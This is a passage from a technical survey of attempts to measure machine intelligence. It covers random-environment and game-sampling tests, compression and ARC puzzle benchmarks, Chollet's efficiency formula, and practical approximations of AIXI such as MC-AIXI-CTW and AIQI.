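The algorithm starts each environment knowing nothing and fills in a table of expected rewards. A test of general intelligence that puts people level with it needs an explanation. Legg and Veness report that the project estimated the complexity of an environment by compressing a description of it with gzip, a common program for shrinking files, which is a crude method for such short descriptions. Errors in these estimates could have affected which environments came up, but they can hardly explain the tie, because people and algorithm faced the same environments and the score was a plain average of the rewards.

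The environments are a more likely cause. Insa-Cabrera and colleagues point out that they were small and free of noise, so Q-learning could represent the whole situation in its table. With three cells, the agent, Good and Evil can be arranged in only 18 ways, and the agent has 20 steps to encounter them. With nine cells there are 648 arrangements and 80 steps, so the explanation is weaker for larger environments, although many arrangements never occur because the pattern repeats. People also couldn't apply what they had learned in one exercise to the next, because the environments were unrelated. Legg and Veness suspect that simple random patterns suit algorithms better than people.

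The environments also lacked other agents that react to what the player does. Hernández-Orallo and Dowe had raised this problem before the experiment. Living things evolved among competitors and partners, but the chance that a randomly generated environment contains anything intelligent is almost zero. They cite a study of children and apes in which children and chimpanzees had very similar skills with physical objects, but children were better at dealing with others. A test without other agents therefore leaves out something that people are especially good at. Hernández-Orallo and Dowe suggested first testing agents alone and then putting agents of similar ability into the same environment.

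The third possibility is that the definition of intelligence behind the test is wrong. The tie is poor evidence against Υ, since the test is so different from it. Legg and Veness object that the test's environments do not come from a universal machine. A tie on a more faithful test would not refute Υ either, because Legg and Hutter had wondered whether people would outscore some learning algorithms. The tie does count against Λone as a common scale for people and machines. Much of people's effectiveness comes from what they already know about space, objects and other people, and the designers kept as much of this knowledge as they could out of the test to be fair to other kinds of subject. The remaining task was to learn tiny abstract worlds from scratch, and the tie may well have been an accurate result for that task.

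Insa-Cabrera and colleagues later took a similar view. They wrote that the test was a step in the right direction but missed some components of intelligence needed to put different kinds of individuals on the right scale. They also stressed that it was only a prototype and did not adapt its difficulty to the player. They thought it was still an open question whether anyone could construct a universal test at all.

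### Sampling games

Randomly generated worlds may have too little in common with anything people care about. *Measuring Intelligence through Games* (Schaul, Togelius and Schmidhuber, 2011) proposes sampling games instead. Games have a natural reward, the score, and people have designed them so that beginners can make some progress and experts can go much further. Together, games require a wide range of skills, including planning, memory and predicting an opponent.

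The tester would write games in a special description language and choose them with a probability that halves for each extra bit of complexity. A game's complexity is the length of its description as written plus the logarithm of its running time. The tester doesn't have to search for the shortest description, so measuring complexity takes almost no computation. If a game includes a fixed opponent, the opponent's program counts as part of the description, so a game against a strong chess program is much less likely to be chosen than one against a simple program.

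Each agent gets a fixed amount of time per game and decides when to stop practising. The game then restarts, and only the agent's average score after the restart counts. An agent that never declares itself ready scores zero. The restart matters in an environment where one wrong move is fatal, because the agent can make that move during practice and avoid it afterwards. Testers can also compare very different agents, because one that reasons without learning can skip practice, while one that evolves its strategy can practise for nearly all of its time.

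The choice of language now matters in the way the choice of reference machine did. Schaul and colleagues note that noughts and crosses takes two pages in the language of the Stanford General Game Playing Competition and six lines in Ludi, a language designed for board games. If each character takes 8 bits, each extra character makes a game 256 times less likely to come up. A game that comes up regularly in one language could therefore almost never come up in another. Schaul and colleagues wanted a language that could describe many kinds of games briefly, with few of them trivial or impossible, and they admitted that these aims conflict.

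Schaul and colleagues expected critics to object that most games drawn at random would be meaningless. They answered that every agent fails at an impossible game and any reasonable agent masters a trivial one, so the remaining games decide the ranking. This is correct, but the useless games still take up time. If only one game in a hundred separates two agents, a sample of 1,000 games provides about ten useful comparisons. Schaul and colleagues suggested checking in advance whether a game is playable and learnable, which would help. They also answered the objection that simple games should not count most by pointing out that a short description can produce a hard game, such as Go. That is a fair defence of the weights, but it also means that a tester cannot judge a game's difficulty from its calculated complexity.

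They recommended that existing competitions gradually move towards this kind of test, for example by breaking Super Mario Bros into components and recombining them into new games. This partly happened. Schaul published a Video Game Description Language in 2013, and the General Video Game AI competition, which began in 2014, used it to test programs on games they had not seen before. But people wrote those games by hand, and the organisers did not draw them at random or weight them by complexity, so the scores could rank entrants on a varied set of games but not estimate Υ.

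## Using compression and puzzle benchmarks as substitutes

Running a language model through thousands of interactive environments takes a lot of computing. Two substitutes need less and are still somewhat related to Kolmogorov complexity. The first is how well the model compresses text, which anyone with access to its probabilities can measure in a single pass. The second is how well it solves puzzles that people designed with an uncomputable definition of intelligence in mind.

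### From prediction loss to code length

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and assigns a probability to every possible next token. Arithmetic coding uses these probabilities to compress the text. It encodes a token of probability p in about −log₂ p bits, so the more likely a token is, the fewer bits it takes.

If a model gives the four tokens of "The cat sat." probabilities of 1/16, 1/64, 1/8 and 1/2, encoding them takes 4, 6, 3 and 1 bits, or 14 in total. The sentence has 12 characters, including the spaces and the full stop, so this is 14/12 = 1.17 bits per character, compared with 8 in a plain text file. The "loss" that developers try to reduce during training is the same quantity, usually in natural logarithms and averaged over tokens. Here it is 2.43 per token, which converts to 14 bits when multiplied by four tokens and divided by 0.693, the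 natural logarithm of 2. Counting bits per character puts models that divide text into different tokens on the same scale.

The compressed text is not yet a program that prints the original. Such a program also needs the decoder and the model itself, so

K(x) ≤ code length + length of the model + length of the decoder

A model with 7 billion parameters of 16 bits each takes up 112 billion bits. If it compresses 131 million characters to 0.6 bits each, the compressed text takes up 79 million bits. A program that prints the text this way must include both the model and the compressed text, so it is over 100 times longer than the uncompressed text, which takes up only about a billion bits. The model would have to compress about 15 billion characters at this rate before it saved more bits than its parameters take up. Researchers usually leave the parameters out of the count. That is reasonable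 when they compare models on text that none of them has seen, but the resulting number is no longer a bound on K.

Even with everything counted, a code length is only an upper bound on K. *The KoLMogorov Test* (Yoran, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of 74 numbers that include regular runs such as 110, 113, 116 and take 592 bits to store directly. The compression program gzip does not shorten them, and a language model compresses them to 416 bits, not counting its parameters. A six-instruction program in a small language designed for such sequences needs 320 bits, but nobody has shown that this is the minimum.

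### How closely compression tracks benchmark scores

Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Compression Represents Intelligence Linearly*, compared compression with benchmark performance in 31 public language models. They collected recent web pages, computer code and mathematics papers that the models were unlikely to have seen in training, and measured how many bits per character each model needed to compress them. They also averaged each model's scores on 12 benchmarks of knowledge, coding and mathematics. The correlation between bits per character and average score was −0.93 overall and about −0.95 in each of the three areas, negative because better models need fewer bits. A straight line predicted the overall average to within about 3 percentage points.

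The overall figure is based on at most 19 of the 31 models, because nine specialised in code and three in mathematics, and these took only the tests in their own area. Huang and colleagues also excluded the three Qwen models from the mathematics fit because those models had probably seen benchmark questions in training. The Qwen models scored higher than their compression predicted. The exclusion is defensible, and it illustrates an advantage of compression as a measure, since a tester can replace the text with newer material at any time.

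The correlation is much weaker, however, when the compressed text doesn't suit the benchmark. Huang and colleagues found this when they compared mathematics scores with the compression of ordinary web pages, and knowledge scores with the compression of code, so their description of the relationship as a "universal principle" goes too far. The relationship also may not be linear. *Is Compression Really Linear with Code Intelligence?* (2025) tested code models on a wider set of programming languages and tasks and found a logarithmic relationship, which looks linear over a short enough range. The correlation also doesn't show that compression causes ability, because larger models with more training tend to do better at both.

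Huang and colleagues included only base models, which are trained only to predict raw text. Developers normally train a model further to follow instructions, use tools or reason before it answers. After this post-training, a model no longer predicts arbitrary text in the same way, so its bits per character may get worse while it becomes more useful. The correlation therefore can't be used to rank the assistants and agents that most people use. Leaving these models out matters a great deal. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), a paper by the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs a series of puzzle benchmarks, reports that base models still do poorly even on the oldest of these puzzles. It attributes later progress to reasoning at the time of the test.

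Compression also doesn't test action. Like the letter series in the C-test, a text never requires the model to explore, choose between a safe and a risky move, or deal with the consequences of a mistake. A perfect compression score would not show how well a model can search through possible futures, which AIXI must do in addition to making predictions.

### Asking for the program itself

The KoLMogorov Test comes closer to the definition of K. The model receives a sequence of numbers and must write the shortest program that prints it. A tester can run the program and compare the output, so a program with the wrong output never passes. Yoran and colleagues used 1 MB each of recorded speech in several formats, Wikipedia text and human DNA, cut into sequences of 128 bytes. They also generated synthetic sequences with random programs that repeat, reverse and combine simpler ones.

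The table gives the share of programs that printed the right sequence and the average gzipped length of the correct programs, as a multiple of the length of the gzipped data. A multiple above 1 means that gzip alone compresses the data better.

| Data | GPT-4o: correct | GPT-4o: length | Llama-3.1-405B: correct | Llama-3.1-405B: length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speech, 16-bit | 69.5% | 1.34 | 35.6% | 1.66 |
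| Speech, 8-bit | 36.4% | 1.43 | 15.0% | 1.66 |
| Speech, main features only | 83.8% | 1.33 | 29.6% | 1.58 |
| DNA | 50.3% | 1.73 | 24.8% | 2.06 |
| Text | 54.2% | 1.94 | 6.5% | 3.17 |
| Synthetic | 44.7% | 1.65 | 33.3% | 2.18 |

The 83.8 per cent is less impressive than it looks. Yoran and colleagues inspected a random sample of correct programs and found that over 95 per cent of those for natural data simply wrote out the input, compared with only 20 per cent of those for synthetic data. For speech, text and DNA, the share of correct programs therefore mainly measures how reliably a model copies 128 numbers.

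Yoran and colleagues also trained their own models on a million pairs of synthetic sequences and the programs that produce them. The larger model solved 92.5 per cent of new synthetic sequences, with programs about half as long as the gzipped data. It solved almost none of the natural data because it had learned only the patterns of the synthetic generator.

A model can also fail to compress natural data because the data contains few patterns. Much of a 128-byte snippet of speech may be noise, and since K is uncomputable, the tester can't tell whether the model missed a pattern or there was none to find. Yoran and colleagues present the uncomputability as an advantage, because a benchmark based on K can never saturate, but it also means that nobody knows what a good score would be. The test stops any program after five seconds, so programs must be fast as well as short. All the models tested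 date from 2024 or earlier, so the results don't show how well current models would do.

Hector Zenil and colleagues proposed another such test, SuperARC, in 2025. They objected that gzip detects statistical repetition but misses the rule that generates a sequence, so they based their test on algorithmic probability, another name for the universal prior. They reported that language models did poorly and that their own method, which combines symbolic search with neural networks, did better on short binary sequences. These sequences are the easiest case for their approach, because researchers can estimate the prior of a very short string by running huge numbers of tiny programs. The result does not show that the method would do better on longer or more natural data.

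### Chollet's formula

In *On the Measure of Intelligence*, Chollet (2019) objected to measuring intelligence by skill, because a developer can give a system skill at almost any task with enough training data or built-in knowledge. A person needs intelligence to learn to play chess well, but a chess program may owe its skill entirely to its programmers. Chollet therefore defined intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires skill at tasks it was not prepared for.

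His definition separates the learning system from the "skill program" it produces. The system trains on a task, then hands over a fixed program, which faces new situations from the same task. In slightly simplified notation, the system's intelligence is

I = average over tasks of [ ω · θ · Σ Pr(C) · GD / (P + E) ]

Here θ is the required skill level and ω is the value the tester places on reaching it. The sum covers every course of training C that gets the system to that level and weights each by its probability Pr(C), so a system that succeeds only half the time loses half its score. The other three terms compare the lengths of shortest programs. Suppose the shortest program that solves a task is 1,000 bits long.

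| Term | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| P, priors | Share of the solution that the untrained system already contains | 200 bits, or 0.2 |
| E, experience | Relevant information, new to the system, that it receives in training | 800 bits, or 0.8 |
| GD, generalization difficulty | Share still missing from the untrained system combined with the shortest program that is perfect in training | 600 bits, or 0.6 |

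The ratio is 0.6/(0.2 + 0.8) = 0.6. A slower learner has to receive the same information several times, and each repetition counts toward E because the system has not yet absorbed the information. If this raises E to 2.8, the ratio falls to 0.2. A system that contains the full solution from the start scores about zero, because nothing is left to generalize.

The third term departs from the usual preference for short programs. Chollet imagines learning to label points on a line from two examples, −0.75 (false) and 0.15 (true). One of the shortest rules that fits is "true if above zero", but it fails on the next point, −0.1, which is also true. A longer program that stores both examples and copies the label of the nearer one gets it right. Chollet concludes that preparing for an uncertain future requires information that seemed useless in the past. Solomonoff's predictor allows for this by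 keeping the longer rules but giving them smaller weights.

Chollet did not evaluate his formula for any system, and the ARC Prize Foundation's scores do not use it. P, E and GD all depend on the length of the shortest solution, which is uncomputable. Because the formula takes differences and ratios of such lengths, a longer search for shorter solutions can raise or lower the estimate. Recognising a solution is also a problem, because Chollet defines skill as the average over infinitely many test runs. The result also depends on the reference machine, as Υ does. Chollet wrote that fully measuring prior knowledge would generally be impractical and recommended comparing only systems with similar priors.

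*A Neural Affinity Framework for Abstract Reasoning* (2025) claims to put the formula's terms into practice. It supplies priors through generated practice tasks, uses a classification of tasks to analyse generalization difficulty, and measures learning efficiency by training models further. These substitutes for the terms don't yield a value of I.

*On a measure of intelligence* (2024), written as a dialogue, also questions the idea behind the formula. It accepts that efficient learning is a sign of intelligence but doubts that the whole everyday concept reduces to it. Chollet would probably not object, since he claimed only that his definition was useful, not that it was the one true definition.

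### Building ARC by hand

Chollet made the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), later renamed ARC-AGI-1, to test for this kind of intelligence. Each puzzle shows about three pairs of coloured grids. The solver must find the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. In one puzzle the rule is to complete a symmetrical pattern, and in another it is to extend a line that bounces off obstacles. The answer must be correct in every cell, and the solver gets three attempts.

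Each term of the formula became a decision by the designer.

| Term in the formula | What ARC does instead |
|---|---|
| Tasks and their values | People wrote most of the 1,000 puzzles, and each test puzzle counts the same |
| Priors | Chollet listed the knowledge he assumed, such as objects, small numbers and basic geometry |
| Experience | Every solver gets the same few examples |
| Generalization difficulty | Puzzles are unlike one another, and 200 stayed private |
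| Required skill | An exact answer within three attempts |

Chollet made ARC's puzzles by hand. He avoided generating them from a master program, as the C-test does, because a solver could then succeed by working out how that program operates. But nobody can calculate the difficulty of a handmade puzzle, and he listed this among ARC's weaknesses under the heading "Generalization is not quantified".

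The ARC score is the share of puzzles solved, and it is not divided by P + E. The designers could fix the number of examples in the test, but they could not control what a system had learned beforehand. A model that had practised on millions of similar puzzles could score very well on ARC and very badly on the formula.

The ARC Prize Foundation believes that something like this happened, deliberately or not, with ARC-AGI-1 and its harder successor, ARC-AGI-2. Developers can have a model invent puzzles, solve them, check the answers and train on the successful reasoning. As evidence, the *ARC-AGI-3* paper cites a test of Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think. The prompt contained only numbers and did not mention ARC or colours, yet the model's reasoning referred to 3 as green and 6 as magenta, matching ARC's colour code. The test shows that the model had learned about ARC, but it does not measure how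 much that knowledge helped.

### Scores

ARC-AGI-3, which the foundation released in March 2026, replaces the grid puzzles with small games. A player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells and has a handful of possible actions, but gets no instructions and has to discover the goal. The score for a level is basically (h/a)², where h is the number of actions in a typical successful human attempt and a is the number the player takes. A system that needs twice as many actions as the human gets 25 per cent for the level, and one that needs ten times as many gets 1 per cent. Later levels count for more.

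The foundation says people can solve all of the games. This means that at least two of the ten people who tried each game completed it, not that the average person can complete every one.

| Benchmark | Date | System | Conditions | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 | July 2026 | Claude Opus 5 | Verified by ARC Prize | 97.5% |
| ARC-AGI-2 | 2025 | NVARC, 4 billion parameters | Competition with limited computing | 24% |
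| ARC-AGI-3 | March 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Launch rules, no harness | 0.5% |
| ARC-AGI-3 | September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | Standard harness | 62.7% |
| ARC-AGI-3 | September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | Provider Adapter harness | 99.9% |

The ARC-AGI-1 figure comes from ARC Prize's July 2026 page on Claude Opus 5. The best competition entry solved about 20 per cent in 2020 and about 54 per cent in 2024. The ARC-AGI-2 figure is for a small model working within the competition's limits, and does not show what the largest models can do.

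Both September scores on ARC-AGI-3 are for the same model on the same private games, but they were obtained with different harnesses, the software that passes information between the model and the game. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* states that the Standard harness carries forward notes the model selects, while the Provider Adapter preserves the model's reasoning from one request to the next and condenses long histories. *GPT-6 Astra scores 62.7% on interactive reasoning benchmark, near-perfect with custom adapter* (Buntz, 2026) reported both scores on 3 September.

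The harness made a bigger difference than reasoning effort. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that Astra scored 96.7 per cent in the adapter with its reasoning effort set to none, 34 points more than it scored in the Standard harness at maximum effort. The article also corrects a widely repeated comparison between Astra's 99.9 per cent and the 7.8 per cent of an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, which had used the Standard harness. At launch, the foundation had ruled out harnesses for official scores, so part of the rise since March may come from the change in conditions.

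ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that on 96 per cent of levels, Astra used fewer actions than the median person tested. Greg Kamradt of the ARC Prize Foundation, quoted in OpenAI's announcement, described this as "effectively reaching human parity on the benchmark". The comparison covers only actions, and *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) notes that a system can do any amount of internal computation without losing points. Astra's two runs cost about $26,000 and $19,000 for 55 games, or roughly $350 to $470 per game.

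### What the formula contributed

ARC-AGI-3 comes closer to Chollet's definition than the earlier versions because it measures how much experience a player needs. But it counts every action equally, whereas Chollet's experience term, E, includes only relevant information that is new to the system. The benchmark still has no term for priors, so two systems that finish a game in 50 actions get the same score even if one has practised on thousands of similar games.

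The designers relied mostly on their own judgement. They invented the games, decided which knowledge to assume, and discarded games that too few people could finish. They also used program length to check that games were different enough. Two games were too similar if a single program could solve both and was at least 50 per cent shorter than two separate solutions combined. For example, if the separate solutions had 400 and 600 lines and a joint one had 480, the games would be too similar. This check is a rough, computable version of the comparisons in the formula. It uses programs that people or machines have found instead of the shortest possible ones.

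The formula also gave reason to check a model's training before accepting its ARC score as a measure of intelligence. It has prior knowledge in its denominator, and the ARC Prize Foundation now blames prior knowledge for inflated scores on the first two benchmarks.

CompressARC, a program by Isaac Liao and colleagues, looks for the shortest combined description of a rule and the grids, and trains only on the puzzle it is trying to solve. According to ARC Prize, it solves about 20 to 34 per cent of ARC-AGI-1 and 4 per cent of ARC-AGI-2. It scores far below Claude Opus 5 but starts with far less knowledge, so the formula could in principle rank it higher. Nobody can tell whether it does without knowing the value of P for both systems.

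Chollet acknowledged in 2019 that he had not established whether ARC scores predict performance elsewhere. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) raises the concern that the benchmarks may measure aptitude for one class of abstract puzzle instead of general intelligence. *PotARCin* (2026) first tests a narrower version of this concern, namely whether a model that has solved an ARC-AGI-1 puzzle can use the rule it inferred in closely related tasks, as one would expect if it had acquired a skill in Chollet's sense.

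## Building agents that approximate AIXI

Most of the systems that take these tests are not based on AIXI. Some researchers, however, have started from AIXI's formula and replaced each part that no program can compute with something a workstation can run. If such an agent does well, the reason could be the formula, the replacements or easy tasks.

*A Monte-Carlo AIXI Approximation* (Veness, Ng and colleagues, 2009) presented the best-known agent of this kind, MC-AIXI-CTW. AIXI learns by weighing all programs against its experience and plans by searching all possible futures. MC-AIXI-CTW instead learns with context tree weighting (CTW), a 1995 method for predicting sequences of bits, and plans with Monte Carlo tree search, which Go programs had already used successfully. Under the name MC-AIXI, it led the AIQ ranking in the longest episodes.

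### From all programs to all small trees

The agent turns every action, observation and reward into bits and predicts the observations and rewards one bit at a time. Its hypotheses are suffix trees, which use the most recent bits to select a prediction. One tree might distinguish three cases: the last bit was 1, the last two bits were 1 and then 0, or the last two bits were both 0. For each case, the agent counts the zeros and ones that came next. After *a* zeros and *b* ones, the predicted probability that the next bit is 1 is (*b* + ½)/(*a* + *b* + 1), which is one half before any data and 0.9 after four ones and no zeros.

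A tree of depth at most d is either a single case or a split on the latest bit, with a tree of depth at most d − 1 on each side. The number of such trees, N(d), is therefore N(d − 1)² + 1, which gives 1, 2, 5, 26, 677 and 458,330 for depths 0 to 5. Veness and colleagues used a depth of 96 for five of their nine games. At that depth, the number of trees has about 10^28 digits.

Each tree's starting weight halves for every bit needed to describe its shape. The length of this description replaces Kolmogorov complexity and is easy to compute. When the depth limit is 2, the tree without splits takes one bit and has a weight of 1/2. The other four trees each take three bits and have a weight of 1/8.

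CTW never lists the trees. It stores one count of zeros and ones at each node and combines the nodes from the bottom up:

P(node) = ½ · P(bits seen here, as a single case) + ½ · P(left branch) · P(right branch)

The two halves correspond to the two options for a tree, stopping at this node or splitting again. A node at the maximum depth cannot split, so only the first option remains. Multiplying out the brackets gives one term for every possible tree, with the right weight. A new bit changes the counts only along one path from the root to the bottom, so at depth 4 the agent updates 5 nodes instead of 677 trees, and at depth 96 it updates 97 nodes.

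Suppose the depth limit is 1 and, after an initial 0, the agent sees 1, 0, 1, 0, 1, 0, 1, 0. The tree without a split uses a single count, four zeros and four ones, and assigns this sequence a probability of 0.0011. The tree that splits on the previous bit uses separate counts for what follows a 0, which is always a 1, and what follows a 1, which is always a 0, so it assigns the sequence a probability of 0.0748. Both trees started with equal weight. The second now has 98.6 per cent of the total weight, and the mixture gives a probability of 89 per cent that the next bit is a 1.

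### Sampling possible futures

The largest of the nine games is a version of Pacman with four actions and 24 bits of observation and reward per cycle. If every combination of bits were possible, looking four cycles ahead would mean searching 2 × 10^31 futures. MC-AIXI-CTW instead ran 500 simulations per decision while it learned the game.

Each simulation chooses actions and draws the environment's replies at random from the CTW mixture. It adds one new position to a search tree, plays random actions from there to the horizon, and updates the average reward of every position it passed through. Within the search tree, it picks the action with the highest value of

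average reward + C · √(log T / Tₐ)

where the average is rescaled to lie between 0 and 1, T is the number of earlier simulations that reached this position and Tₐ is the number that then tried action a. Suppose 90 simulations tried action A and averaged 0.6, while 10 tried B and averaged 0.5. With C = 1, A scores 0.83 and B scores 1.18, so the next simulation tries B. Poor actions still get an occasional check, but most of the simulations go to promising ones.

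The agent temporarily adds the simulated replies to its CTW counts so, like AIXI, it can recognise when an action would give it useful information. However, it looks only 2 to 12 cycles ahead, depending on the game, and the benefit of information often comes later. Veness and colleagues therefore made it act at random much of the time during training. In the game Tiger, it still chose 36 per cent of its actions at random after 10,000 cycles.

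### Nine games

For eight of the games, the table shows how much training and search the agent needed to play at or near the optimum. The agent's average reward is calculated over 5,000 further cycles without random exploration. The last column shows the result with a simpler planner, which tries each possible first action, simulates random play after it, and builds no search tree.

| Game | Training cycles | Simulations per action | Seconds per action | Average reward | With simpler planner |
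|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-dimensional maze | 5,000 | 250 | 0.1 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Cheese maze | 2,500 | 500 | 0.5 | 1.28 | 1.25 |
| Tiger | 25,000 | 25,000 | 10.6 | 1.12 | 1.11 |
| Extended Tiger | 50,000 | 25,000 | 12.6 | 3.97 | −0.97 |
| 4 × 4 grid | 25,000 | 500 | 0.3 | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| Noughts and crosses | 500,000 | 2,500 | 4.1 | 0.60 | 0.59 |
| Biased rock-paper-scissors | 10,000 | 5,000 | 2.5 | 0.25 | 0.20 |
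| Kuhn poker | 5,000,000 | 250 | 0.1 | 0.06 | 0.06 |

In Tiger, one door hides gold and the other a tiger. Opening the gold door gives a reward of 10, and opening the tiger's door gives −100. Listening gives −1 and a report of the tiger's position that is correct 85 per cent of the time. Opening the door reported safe loses 6.5 on average after one report, but gains 6.7 after two matching reports. A player who listens until one side leads by two reports earns about 1.08 per cycle in the long run, so the agent's 1.12 matches this strategy, allowing for chance variation.

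In rock-paper-scissors, the opponent repeats rock after winning with it and otherwise plays at random. The best reply is to play scissors, which loses to rock a third of the time, and then beat the repeated rock with paper. This earns 0.25 per round, which the agent achieved. In Kuhn poker, which uses only three cards, the opponent plays perfectly and the most the agent can earn is 1/18, or 0.056. The agent reached this, but only after five million cycles.

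The search tree made a large difference only in Extended Tiger, where the player must sit to listen and stand to open a door. The simpler planner evaluates each action as if all later play were random, so it rates standing up as dangerous. Its average reward of −0.97 is about what a player would get by always listening. Veness and colleagues concluded that in most of these games, learning an accurate model mattered more than planning several steps ahead.

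In Pacman, the agent could sense only nearby walls, any food or ghosts in its line of sight, and rough signals of food close by. It learned to avoid walls, find food and run from ghosts, and it kept improving with more training and search. Veness and colleagues noted that it had not learned to chase ghosts after eating a power pill. But the rewards they list include none for catching a ghost, so the agent had little incentive to chase them.

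Veness and colleagues also ran two other general learning agents, U-Tree and Active-LZ, and MC-AIXI-CTW matched or beat both in every comparison. Active-LZ learned much more slowly and could not play noughts and crosses because it had to go through every possible observation in each cycle. U-Tree did well in most games but became too slow for long runs. Veness and colleagues had to write their own version of U-Tree because no reference program was publicly available. They tuned it for each game, and did the same with MC-AIXI-CTW's depth, horizon and exploration. The comparison therefore shows that MC-AIXI-CTW is competitive on small problems after some tuning, but not that one fixed agent can handle all of them.

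### Guarantees for a smaller class of environments

AIXI's predictions improve in every computable environment. If an environment has a 200-bit program, the expected total of AIXI's squared prediction errors is at most 200 · ln 2, or about 139, however long AIXI runs. Veness and colleagues proved a similar result for CTW, but only for environments where a fixed rule determines how the next observation and reward depend on a limited stretch of recent history. The expected total error then grows at most logarithmically with the number of cycles, so the average error per cycle still shrinks to zero.

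These conditions exclude many environments with very short programs. For example, a tree of depth 96 cannot represent an environment that repeats the bit it sent 100 bits earlier. If the delay is 50 bits, a suitable tree exists, but it has to split on every bit in between, which produces 2^50 cases (about 10^15), and the agent must learn a separate prediction for each. In Pacman, where a cycle takes 26 bits, a depth of 96 covers fewer than four cycles of history.

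| Property of AIXI | In MC-AIXI-CTW |
|---|---|
| Learns to predict every computable environment | Proved for unchanging environments with limited memory |
| Prefers environments with short programs | Prefers small trees |
| Plans optimally for its own beliefs | Approached as the number of simulations grows without limit, up to a fixed horizon |
| Average reward approaches the best possible, if any policy can achieve this throughout the class | Argued for environments where every mistake is reversible |

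The argument in the last row is incomplete, as Veness and colleagues say. Their theorem covers mixtures of a countable set of models, whereas CTW mixes uncountably many because the probabilities in its trees can take any value. The theorem also assumes exact planning for the agent's whole remaining life.

*Open Problems in Universal Induction & Intelligence* (2009) compares how practical programs relate to AIXI with how game-playing programs approximate minimax, the theory of perfect play in games such as chess. The comparison fits only the planning half of MC-AIXI-CTW. A chess program with more time comes closer to perfect play in the same game. MC-AIXI-CTW with more simulations comes closer to optimal planning for its mixture of trees, but more search doesn't turn that mixture into AIXI's mixture of programs.

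The experiments support Veness and colleagues' claim that AIXI's theory can motivate a practical design. Following the theory, they combined a weighted mixture of models with a search through possible futures, and the resulting agent worked on small problems. But the results are not evidence that Υ measures intelligence or that AIXI would behave well in environments the trees cannot represent. Veness and colleagues thought it unrealistic to expect their agent to cope with real images or sound.

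### Predicting one's own actions

Searching possible futures takes a lot of computation, and in 2023 Elliot Catt and colleagues proposed Self-AIXI, an agent that avoids this search. Self-AIXI has a mixture of policies as well as a mixture of environments. *Universal AI maximizes Variational Empowerment* (2025) explains that it gives more weight to the policies that best predict its own actions. It values an action by estimating the reward it would get if it took that action now and then behaved as it predicts it will. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (2025) suggests that human planning is similar, because people plan without knowing which strategy they will end up following.

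Self-AIXI can get stuck. Suppose turning right gives a reward of 0.5, while turning left leads to a choice between rewards of 1 and 0. AIXI values turning left at 1, because it assumes it will then make the better choice. If Self-AIXI predicts only a 30 per cent chance that it will choose the 1, it values turning left at 0.3 and turns right. It would in fact choose the 1 after turning left, but it doesn't learn this because it keeps turning right.

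Catt and colleagues offered a proof that Self-AIXI eventually does as well as possible. Kim and Lee (2026), in *A Model-Free Universal AI*, object that the proof depends on unjustified assumptions. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) proves that Self-AIXI fails to converge to AIXI for some combination of a computable environment and a reference machine. Kim and Lee's remedy is to make the agent act at random with a small fixed probability forever. Its expected reward then eventually stays within a small amount ε of the best possible, where ε depends on how often it acts at random.

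Kim and Lee's result still requires a "grain of truth", meaning that the agent's own policy must be among the policies it considers. This is hard to arrange because the agent's policy depends on the whole mixture of policies it considers. A mixture of all computable policies doesn't include the agent's own, which is uncomputable. The known solution uses a reflective oracle, a hypothetical device that answers questions about programs, including programs that consult it, so the agent in the theorem can't be run.

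### Learning values without a model

AIXI, MC-AIXI-CTW and Self-AIXI all predict what the environment will do. Many practical learning methods, including Q-learning, are model-free, meaning they learn how much reward to expect from an action without predicting the observations that follow. Kim and Lee designed AIQI, the first model-free agent proven to eventually come close to the best possible reward in general environments.

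AIQI applies universal induction to its own future rewards. At each cycle, it predicts for every possible action the total discounted reward over the next H cycles, rounded down to one of M levels. It takes the action with the highest prediction, except in a fraction τ of cycles, when it acts at random. It learns from the totals it received, but the total for a cycle is known only H cycles later. AIQI therefore rotates among N predictors. Each learns from every Nth cycle, and N is large enough that the total from a predictor's last turn is known before its next one.

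The theorem specifies how large these numbers must be. Suppose each reward counts 0.9 times as much as the one before it, and AIQI must come within 0.1 of the best possible value.

| Setting | Sufficient for the theorem | Rock-paper-scissors experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Cycles of reward predicted, H | 66 | 4 |
| Number of predictors, N | 104 | 4 |
| Levels of reward, M | 1,000 | 9 |
| Lasting share of random actions, τ | 0.1% | 1% |

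The theorem also requires a grain of truth, and it doesn't specify how long the agent will take to reach the guaranteed result. The experiments used CTW as the predictor and set N equal to H. The proof requires N to be larger than H for any useful accuracy, whatever the discount, so the experiments do not test the theorem.

Kim and Lee compared AIQI-CTW with MC-AIXI-CTW in rock-paper-scissors, Kuhn poker and the 4 × 4 grid, with eight runs each. AIQI-CTW did better for the same computing budget because it does not search. But Kim and Lee stopped MC-AIXI-CTW after 10,000 cycles and gave AIQI-CTW 100,000. Veness and colleagues needed five million cycles for near-optimal Kuhn poker, and in the grid they used 500 simulations per action, compared with Kim and Lee's 40. Kim and Lee acknowledge that MC-AIXI-CTW can play these games optimally with orders of magnitude more computing, so their result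 is about speed on a small budget.

Random actions allow AIQI to guarantee that it eventually comes within less than 1/4 of the best possible value in every computable environment, which no deterministic policy, including AIXI, can do. Like the guarantees for BayesExp and Thompson sampling, this one means little once the agent is in a trap.

AIQI is worse than AIXI at learning from someone else's behaviour. In a simplified version of Kim and Lee's example, the reward for an episode is 1 if the player presses button 1 every time, 0 if the player starts with button 1 but later presses another, and 0.2 if the player starts with another button. Suppose AIQI learns from the records of a player who presses button 1 throughout in only 10 per cent of the episodes that start with it. The average reward for starting with button 1 in those records is 0.1, so AIQI starts with another button. AIXI learns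 how the game works, whoever is playing, and can work out that pressing button 1 every time gives a reward of 1.

### Pretraining as approximate universal prediction

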